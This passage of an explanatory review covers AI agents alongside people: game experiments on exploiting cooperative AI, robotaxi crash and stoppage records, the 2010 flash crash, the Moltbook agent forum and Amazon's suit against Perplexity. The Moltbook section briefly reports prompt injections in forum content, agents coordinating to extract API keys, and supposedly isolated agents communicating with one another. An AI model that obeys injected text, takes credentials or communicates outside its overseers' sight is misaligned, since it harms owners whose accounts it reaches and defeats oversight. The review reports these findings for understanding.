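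One of their games was the Trust game. The first player can end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. The AI players cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

The table shows how often people cooperated in each of five games:

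| Game | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, after the other player had cooperated | 75% | 34% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Reciprocity, after the other player had done a favour | 43% | 22% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% (not a significant difference) |

Mistrust does not explain the difference. In the Trust game, 79 per cent of players deciding second expected a human partner to cooperate, and 83 per cent expected an AI agent to do so. It is also unlikely that people simply wanted to beat the machine. In the Stag Hunt, betraying a cooperative partner leaves the partner with nothing but halves the player's own reward from 100 points to 50, and few people did it to either kind of partner. People took advantage of AI agents when they gained from it, and in the Reciprocity game they felt less guilty about exploiting an agent than about exploiting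 a person.

The experiments don't show how people would act if the machine's loss clearly fell on someone else. In one version, the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game, but a passenger stuck at a junction is a more visible victim than an institution. Participants also played the games only once, so nobody could retaliate or build a reputation. In traffic, the same drivers may meet a company's cars every day.

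*Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from LMU, the Munich university where several of the researchers worked, describes what this could mean on roads. Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher, warns that if nobody lets automated cars into traffic, they will cause jams on the side roads. The cars would be safe and polite but would not make transport easier.

This argument for segregation does not depend on road capacity. In Amsterdam Drone Week's *Can man and machine work together?* (2023), Karpus suggested that people and machines should perhaps not interact where their interests conflict and people would be tempted to exploit a cooperative machine. He also reported that, in virtual-reality experiments then under way, people slowed down less often for an empty self-driving car than for a car with a human driver. However, he doubted that anyone could prevent such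 interactions.

Designers could instead make machines less predictable and less accommodating, but Karpus expected ethical objections to that. Karpus and colleagues also discuss letting machines pass as people. They warn that this could backfire, because people who cannot tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine may start to treat other people as they treat machines.

Exploitation also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American ones. In the Trust game, 66 per cent of Japanese participants returned a person's cooperation and 56 per cent returned an AI agent's. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41 per cent cooperated with a person and 42 per cent with an agent. Japanese participants who exploited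 an agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

The researchers describe exploitation as absent in Japan, but their data are also compatible with weaker exploitation there. Neither Japanese difference was statistically significant, and the gap between the countries was clear only in the Trust game. Even so, a car that always gives way could do well in one country and get stuck at junctions in another, and tests in a single country would not reveal this.

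### Delegating a contribution to an agent

Agents can also help people cooperate by holding them to a decision. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game that resembles climate policy because everyone must contribute now to avoid a likely loss later. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reach 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they have a 90 per cent chance of losing it.

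In a fair solution, everyone gives 2 units a round and finishes with 20. A player who gives nothing finishes with 40 if the others make up the shortfall, but they may resent doing so. People who play the game themselves can stop contributing when they see this happen.

In one version, each person instead chose an agent before the game and could not change it afterwards. An earlier account of the experiment, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), describes the five choices. Three kinds of agent gave a fixed amount each round (0, 2 or 4 units). A fourth gave only when the others had given enough in the previous round, and a fifth only when they had not given more than enough. In another version, people set their own agent's rules.

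Groups reached the target in 8 of 12 games when people played for themselves, 13 of 15 when they chose agents to play for them, and 7 of 8 when they programmed the agents. The researchers suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because people cannot give in to temptation or anger halfway through. With so few groups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Mixing people and agents brought no such improvement. Groups of three people and three agents reached the target in 11 of 16 games, about the same rate as people alone. This was despite the fact that these agents came from groups that had succeeded. The people did not know which players were agents, and they wrongly believed that the agents contributed less.

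All-agent groups did best in this game and worst in the two-road game. A likely reason is that a group can reach a savings target if everyone makes the same steady contribution, but it can use two roads well only if its members make different choices. The delegated agents also followed rules that different people had chosen, whereas the agents on the roads all ran on one model with almost the same instructions.

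A larger experiment, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), found less benefit from delegation. The 460 participants played in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50 per cent risk of loss. Some groups could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units a round, and others any whole number from 0 to 4. After the first game, everyone played an unexpected second game and could reprogram their agents.

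When people could choose among three possible contributions, groups that delegated to agents gave more than groups that did not, but were no more likely to reach the target. When there were five possible contributions, 91 per cent of groups without agents reached the target, a significantly higher share than among groups with agents. Payoffs within groups were also more unequal when people delegated.

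The main problem for groups that delegated was meeting the target precisely. People who play for themselves can see how far the group is from its target and adjust, but those who delegate have to anticipate the group's progress when they program the agent. In the first game with three possible contributions, delegating groups gave an average of 92 units, 12 more than they needed. In the second game the average was almost exactly 80, but the groups varied widely. Some contributed more than necessary, while others fell short and risked losing everything they had left.

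## Observation of automated vehicles on public roads

Robotaxis put the integrated design into practice by driving in ordinary city lanes, among people who have not volunteered for an experiment. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet. Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The estimates for all 13 metropolitan areas where Waymo then operated add up to at least 3,600. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

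Robotaxis are still a tiny part of traffic. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in four cities, while people drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas. That is a penetration rate of 0.02 per cent, or one mile in 4,400. The rate has risen since then and is higher in the districts where the cars concentrate, but citywide figures could not reveal an effect on traffic flow when the share is this small. Robotaxis do, however, provide evidence about crashes and blocked roads.

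### Crash rates compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with a benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
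|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The counts include every crash in which another road user and a Waymo car made contact, whoever was at fault.

An independent analysis reached a similar result for injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, examined crash reports that robotaxi companies had sent to the federal government from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, its researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to the police. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate for Waymo 68 per cent below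 that of human drivers, and 81 per cent below for crashes with injuries. The overall rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The two analyses are not fully independent, because both use the federal crash reports and Waymo's own mileage. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and in the IIHS data only Waymo disclosed its driverless miles. The researchers counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether that total included miles with a human supervisor. The good results therefore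 come from one company and may not apply to robotaxis in general.

A growing fleet can also look more dangerous than it is when crash counts are not adjusted for mileage. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, while its crash rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars from the benchmark group, while a collision with a robotaxi usually involves only one car from Waymo's fleet. Counting each collision once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they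 are.

Federal researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense districts.

The first adjustment has a limited effect on the comparison. If the police record only 68 per cent of injury crashes, correcting for the rest multiplies the human rate by about 1.47. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo does not correct the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

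Location has a larger effect on the percentages. Waymo's injury rate is 90 per cent below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71 per cent below it in Phoenix, mainly because the estimated human rates differ (6.71 and 1.95). Waymo's own rates are almost the same (0.67 and 0.56). IIHS found the reverse pattern for all reportable crashes, with Waymo 35 per cent below human drivers in San Francisco and 76 per cent below in Phoenix. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The two comparisons cover different years and kinds of crash, so they can both be right, but a city's percentage alone is a poor measure of how well the cars drive there.

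Other weaknesses are harder to quantify:

- The estimates of human mileage are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
- The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is a fair picture of present traffic, but a sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.
- Many human drivers have older cars with fewer safety features. Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars seems to explain little.
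- Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable result.

The method also leaves out some harm that matters for integration. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash does not count unless one of them touches the robotaxi. Waymo has a sound reason for this rule, since police records treat human drivers the same way, but the comparison could miss crashes that robotaxis cause without being involved in them.

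A lower injury rate per mile does not account for extra driving. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. If each mile with a passenger replaces one mile in a private car, and the robotaxi drives another mile empty, its injury rate per mile with a passenger doubles to about 1.3, still almost two-thirds below the benchmark. But the empty mile also takes up road space, so a service can make streets safer while making them more crowded.

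### The crashes that remain

Driverless cars have not reduced all crashes equally. Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury show much the smallest reduction for front-to-rear collisions:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
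| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. This may be because people run into the back of cars that brake when a human driver would not. Waymo's totals do not show how often its car was the one in front, but it is still possible to calculate an upper limit on this effect.

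A rear-end crash between two cars has one car in front and one behind, so human drivers would be in front in about 85 of the 169 expected crashes. Even if a Waymo car was in front in all 88 of its crashes, people hit Waymo cars from behind about as often as they hit one another. Airbag crashes, for which Waymo makes no correction for unreported cases, numbered 34, against about 29 expected, a difference that could easily be chance. These results are roughly what one would see if Waymo's cars almost never ran into anyone but had the usual risk of being hit.

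This estimate is based on totals and depends partly on the correction for unreported injuries. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes in the front position would fall from 85 to about 57, and the observed 88 would look high. Minor neck injuries may be especially likely to go unreported, which is a reason to make the correction. A breakdown by striking and struck vehicle would settle the question better than assuming the correction is right or wrong.

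### What crash records miss about other drivers

People could change how they drive around robotaxis without changing the crash rate. Drivers might follow robotaxis more closely because they trust them, while the robotaxis' smoother braking offsets the added risk. They might also cut in more often because they expect the robotaxi to give way. In the simulator and in online games, people adjusted to automated partners and sometimes exploited them. Crash reports can't show how often people do this on public roads because they include only encounters that ended in contact.

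To detect behavioural adaptation on real streets, researchers would need to record the paths of ordinary cars behind robotaxis and behind human drivers, at the same places and times of day. They would also need to follow a neighbourhood for months, since drivers meeting their first robotaxi may behave differently from those who see them every day. Operators are well placed to collect this data because a robotaxi's sensors continuously record the surrounding traffic. Comparing only the drivers who are behind a robotaxi could mislead, because impatient ones may already have overtaken it, as drivers could on Interstate 24.

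Companies can respond by making their cars less hesitant. After a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo said it would update its fleet to cross intersections with dark signals "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). A hesitant car holds up the traffic behind it and encourages others to go first. Reducing that hesitation keeps traffic moving, but it leaves less room for other people's mistakes and changes the behaviour that other drivers have learned to expect. Crash rates from before such an update therefore may not predict the rates after it.

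### When a whole fleet stops

On the evening of 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco, which prompted this update. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day without incident. But the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars were left waiting in the road, a risk that crash rates per mile do not measure.

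KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a later city hearing, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis were immobile for at least two minutes. That number may count stops rather than vehicles, since Bloomberg estimated the whole San Francisco fleet at only a little over 1,200 nine months later. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

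Waymo told the hearing it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. As an illustration, if each car normally needs one minute of help an hour, an average of 50 operators are busy, so 70 are enough. If a power cut makes 1,000 of the cars request that help every ten minutes, the work would require 133 operators, and the queue would grow by 63 requests a minute. This could happen without a fault in any single car, because the staffing relies on requests coming at different times and a power cut makes many come at once.

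Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar diagnosis in Fortune (2025), calling the event an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled signals. Human drivers were also stuck, but they did not all depend on the same group of people for permission to move.

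The stoppage also affected emergency services. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve stalled cars 62 times, and first responders moved two more. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo and the city agreed at the March 2026 hearing that they relied too much on first responders to clear disabled cars.

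### What changed after the power cut

By then Waymo had updated the software across its fleet, revised its procedures for power cuts and added staff for large incidents, though it did not say how many. The fire department had recommended linking the cars to the city's "avoid the area" alerts, but Waymo would not commit to doing so. From July 2026, a state law required robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

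The next large stoppage, on 4 July 2026, had a different cause. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours. In a letter described in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), the mayor wrote that cars also stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that some cars idled in the jam until their batteries ran out. The president of the firefighters' union described a chain reaction in which robotaxis travel in a line and all stop if the first cannot determine what to do. Waymo replied that it had served other big events successfully, including World Cup matches.

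Better handling of dark signals could not have prevented this. Each repair addresses a known cause, but the common weakness is that many cars with the same software encounter the same unfamiliar situation at once. In the previous section's two-road experiment, one warning similarly sent nearly all the agents the same way.

Waymo handled a storm on 18 November 2026 more cautiously. It followed the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Several cars still stalled on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Removing cars in advance limits how many can block the road, but it works only for problems that someone can forecast.

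On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan, China, without any outside emergency. Police attributed this to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the stationary cars.

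Crash statistics are poor at capturing citywide shocks such as blackouts, festivals and storms. Waymo's margins of error assume that crashes happen independently of one another, which is reasonable for everyday collisions, and hundreds of millions of miles give a precise estimate of how often those occur. But there have been only a few citywide shocks to learn from, and the damage from each depends on how many identical cars are on the road at the time. A fleet ten times as large could block ten times as many streets even if its crash rate per mile stayed the same.

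Uniformity also has an advantage over human driving, because one update can correct a fault in every car. A regulator could keep much of that benefit and reduce the risk by requiring enough remote staff to handle many problems at once, independent backup systems, and a way for cars to leave the traffic lane without help. It could also cap the number of cars from one operator in a district until the operator shows it can clear them from the road.

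### Reserved and equipped lanes in use

Segregation on public roads is at a much earlier stage. Coyner and Bittner's report on dedicated lanes includes case studies from Europe, the Near East, Japan, Singapore and Canada. They distinguish permanently reserved lanes from those reserved only at certain times.

Japan's night-time priority lane for self-driving trucks on the Shin-Tomei Expressway is temporary, and its hours exclude the morning and evening rush. Trials there can therefore test whether trucks merge safely and respond to roadside warnings, but not whether a reserved lane relieves or worsens congestion at busy times. Other drivers may also use the lane, so a good safety record there would not be evidence for strict segregation.

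Michigan's project on Interstate 94, between Detroit and Ann Arbor, began with a pilot stretch of about three miles, where the state and Cavnue, a road-technology company, chose to equip a lane with roadside sensors. Ordinary drivers could still use the lane at any hour. The pilot tests what information the road's equipment can provide to cars, and it is closer to integration than its usual description as a lane for automated vehicles suggests. In China, the designers of the expressway from Beijing to the new city of Xiong'an set aside inner lanes with automated driving in mind. Designating a lane costs little when a road is new, but it does not affect traffic until automated vehicles use the lane and other vehicles stay out.

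None of these arrangements matches the design in most simulations, a lane that only automated cars may use in heavy traffic. They show that authorities can mark, equip and manage such lanes, but not that the lanes save time or prevent crashes. No throughput measurements from these three roads confirm the simulated gains in capacity. Testing for these effects would require vehicle counts, travel times and crash counts from every lane of the road and from nearby roads, before and after a lane opened.

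If a whole fleet failed in a reserved lane, the stalled cars would leave the ordinary lanes clear for ambulances, an advantage over what happened in San Francisco. But if a wall separated that lane from the others, one stopped car could hold up every automated vehicle behind it, and a tow truck would have trouble reaching the stopped car.

### Why the two designs are hard to compare

Robotaxis carry passengers through dense cities at all hours, while Japan's lane serves freight on an expressway at night. If the lane had fewer crashes per mile, the road type alone could explain it, since expressways have no pedestrians and few places where paths cross. The vehicles, speeds and operators also differ.

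Governments and companies also choose where to use a design for reasons that affect the results. A government may reserve a lane where it has spare capacity, so the lane does little harm, or where many trucks already travel, so the lane fills quickly. Robotaxi companies pick cities with mild weather and many paying customers. Waymo notes that none of the cities in its comparison has much snow. Results from a place that adopted one design are therefore rarely a good guide to how that design would have worked in a place that chose the other.

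Changes within one place are more informative. After California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026, researchers could have compared trips there before and after the ban with trips in states where the cars still used freeways. But Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*), which removed the comparison group. Waymo's published benchmark covers only surface streets, so it cannot show whether the cars were safer than human drivers on freeways.

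An authority that wanted better evidence could open a reserved lane on some stretches of a motorway a year before others, or alternate weekly between reserved and general use on the same stretch. It would have to publish the results for human drivers as well as for automated ones, and run the trial long enough for people to get used to the lane. But until the automated share is much higher, the trial would mostly measure how much worse traffic gets for everyone else when they lose a lane.

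## Observation of software agents online and in markets

Exchanges and websites log every order and post, so researchers can often reconstruct what software agents did in more detail than they can for cars. But the logs seldom show whether a person or a program was acting. This has made it hard to tell who caused a crash in a market that people and programs share, who was posting on a forum meant only for agents, and whether a customer or an AI assistant was shopping through the customer's Amazon account.

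### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 40 minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied the fully electronic market where the collapse began. Traders there buy and sell the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The paper takes its sequence of events from a report by two US regulators.

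At 2.32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, the program would try to sell 2,700 in the next. Heavier trading made it sell faster, even when the extra trading was a reaction to the falling price.

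Fast trading firms and others bought the first contracts. Some of these buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought E-mini contracts and sold shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. By 2.45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

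Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. Many came from private investors' orders, including standing instructions to sell if the price fell to a certain level, so one program in the futures market had affected people who may never have traded futures.

### The part that fast traders played

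Kirilenko and colleagues are more cautious about blaming trading algorithms for the crash than Tomašev and colleagues, who cite their study among other sources and repeat the common view that such algorithms triggered it.

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They classed accounts that bought and sold all day but never held many contracts as intermediaries, and the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders.

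| | High-frequency traders | Other intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts active on an average day, 3–5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of trading volume, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of trading volume, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Most contracts held at once, as a group | About 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Change in trading pattern as prices fell | Not significant | Significant |

The fast traders made up about 0.1 per cent of accounts but a third of the volume, so their penetration rate depends on whether one counts accounts or volume. Their positions were also far too small to absorb the sale. In the minutes before the halt, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought, and the fast traders never held more than about 4,000. Traders who were probably selling shares at the same time bought most of the rest.

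The researchers compared second-by-second changes in the fast traders' holdings with changes in price to see whether these traders behaved differently in the crash. The relationship while prices were falling was much the same as on the three previous days.

The fast traders may still have contributed to the crash. Just before the halt, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, as the price fell significantly further. Behaviour that does no harm on a normal day can make a crash worse when hardly anyone else is buying. The researchers make no causal claim, because prices and holdings affect each other. Their data also covered only completed trades, not the orders that firms withdrew. They conclude that the fast traders did not change their habits when the market ran short of buyers, whereas a textbook market maker would have adjusted.

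Moving these firms to a separate venue would not have prevented the large sale, and it would have removed some of the first buyers. A rule aimed at fast traders would not have covered the program that started the selling, which was simple and belonged to an ordinary investor.

In the same data, trading on ordinary days provides a better argument for some separation. From 3 to 5 May, fast traders made 34 per cent of all purchases that accepted an offer already on the exchange. Their share was 58 per cent of the last 100 contracts bought this way before a price rise and 15 per cent of the first 100 afterwards. This pattern fits stale-quote sniping. If a trader has offered to sell a contract at $100 and news makes it worth $101, a faster trader can accept the offer before the slower one withdraws it, and the slower trader loses a dollar.

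### Halts and delays as separation in time

An exchange can separate fast and slow traders in time. If it put them in different places, it would lose the benefit of a shared market, which is that buyers can find sellers.

The safeguard that stopped the E-mini pauses trading before a chain of automatic sales can move the price by more than 6 index points, a little over half a per cent at the time. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange completes no trades. It then reopens with an auction, as at the start of each trading day. This gives new buyers time to arrive before anyone can sell into an almost empty market. The pause lasted five seconds, which is long for a program but very short for a person, so the first traders to return were probably other programs.

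The price stopped falling when trading resumed, although the mutual fund company still had more than half its contracts to sell. That suggests the pause helped, but a single pause with nothing to compare it to is not proof. The pause also covered only the E-mini, and the shares linked to it kept falling, because stopping one market does little to contain a fall in others closely connected to it. In June 2010, US regulators began testing pauses for individual shares that applied on every exchange at once.

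Delays are much shorter and apply all the time. Suppose a fast firm reacts to news in 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) and a slower one in 300. If the exchange delays every message equally, it still processes the fast firm's message first. But if it waits 350 microseconds before processing orders that accept an existing offer, and processes withdrawals immediately, the slower firm can withdraw its outdated offer in time. A person placing an order would not notice the wait. Offers become less dependable, though, because a trader can withdraw one after someone has tried to accept it.

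Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), whom Kirilenko and colleagues cite, propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for a fraction of a second, treats them as simultaneous and fills the matching ones at a single price. Within each interval, traders compete on price and gain nothing by being first.

None of these methods requires the exchange to know which traders are people. They apply to speed, so a program that trades as slowly as a person is treated like one. Rules that depend on whether a person or a program is acting are much harder to enforce.

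### A forum for agents only

Moltbook, a discussion forum similar to Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Within three days, more than 150,000 had registered. Agents appeared to claim consciousness, start a religion and declare humanity obsolete, and their posts drew worldwide attention. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), a study of the forum, assumed that the "agents only" rule held and described a society with no human users.

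People had been involved in Moltbook from the start. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that researchers at the security company Wiz found the forum's database open to anyone. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that people could also use the flaw to post directly as any agent. Fixing the flaw would not have kept people out, because an agent's owner can always tell it what to post.

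Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to estimate how often owners did this. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent on a regular schedule, which on this forum meant at least four hours apart. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person can prompt one at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people.

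The paper's first two versions, five days apart, gave quite different results:

| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts classified | 7,807, with at least three posts | 9,838, with at least five posts |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Influenced by people | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the change to a longer period of observation and to leaving out the times of comments, which agents can write in response to others. Even so, the percentages clearly depend on the method. They also exclude most agents, since more than 80 per cent of the 55,932 in the second version had posted too little to classify.

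The evidence that irregular timing reveals a person is also weaker than it first seemed. In the first version of Li's paper, irregular accounts posted more promotional material and more often belonged to Twitter accounts with no followers. In the second version, neither the content scores nor the ownership data matched the timing, which left a 44-hour shutdown as the main test. Agents had to log in again when the forum reopened on 3 February, and Li reports that 88 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 37 per cent overall. This would make sense if attentive owners reconnected their agents first. But that contradicts Li's explanation elsewhere for a high share of autonomous accounts after the reopening, which is that scheduled agents needed no reconnection and returned before people did.

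The method can make mistakes in both directions, because an unreliable server can make an unattended agent post irregularly and a person can prompt an agent on a regular schedule. Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to check the method against. The share of accounts that people influenced is therefore uncertain, but the open database and the count of owners show that the "agents only" label did not keep people out.

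### Who started the famous posts

Li also traced each of six themes that had made headlines to the first post containing its keywords. None began with an account whose timing looked clearly autonomous. The claims of consciousness, the religion and the promotion of cryptocurrencies all began with accounts whose timing was irregular. Posts hostile to humanity began with an account whose timing was unclear. But they fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts after the shutdown, which suggests that they had depended on a few owners' efforts. Agents' frequent references to "my human" echoed topics that the forum's instruction file suggested.

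A keyword search can miss an earlier post that used different words, and an irregular account may still have written its first post unprompted. Even so, people had little basis for reading these posts as evidence of what agents do when left alone. Li's claim that human influence fades within a couple of replies is less convincing. The first version based this estimate on features such as length, and replies were much shorter than opening posts whether or not a person had influenced the thread.

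Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32 per cent of the total in the first version, almost all on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so Li concluded that one person was running all four with a script. In the second version, Li found that their comments were more varied than usual, which could mean the accounts had several operators. The four accounts' share of comments later fell to 0.5 per cent.

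Checking that every participant was a machine would not have stopped this, because software did post the comments. Limits on each agent would not have helped much either. If each agent may post ten times a day, an owner with 88 agents can post 880 times. A limit on each owner removes the advantage of registering more agents, but the forum's operators must know who owns each agent.

### Leaks in the other direction

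Moltbook also had effects outside the forum. Li mentions a cryptocurrency that rose 1,800 per cent on the idea that the machines were sentient, and cites research that found prompt injections in 2.6 per cent of the forum's content. A prompt injection is text written to make an AI system follow the writer's instructions. If an agent has access to its owner's email or bank account, a prompt injection could do harm outside the forum. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a later study, cites findings that coordinated groups of agents extracted API keys, the credentials that let software use an online service.

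Moltbook was badly secured, but isolation can also fail under closer supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

### Shops that turn agents away

Amazon has the opposite problem to Moltbook's. It wants to keep other companies' agents out of a shop built for people. Its main dispute is with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step.

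Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents could not use the store. Websites can usually recognise visiting software by its user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request. Perplexity chose not to indicate in this string when an agent was active, which made the assistant harder to block. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under a federal law against computer hacking and a similar Californian law.

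Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that on 9 March 2026 a judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. An appeals court suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, explained that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. Smith reasoned that the law applies to whoever gains access, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person. Because Perplexity's servers communicated only with the user's computer, Smith concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help.

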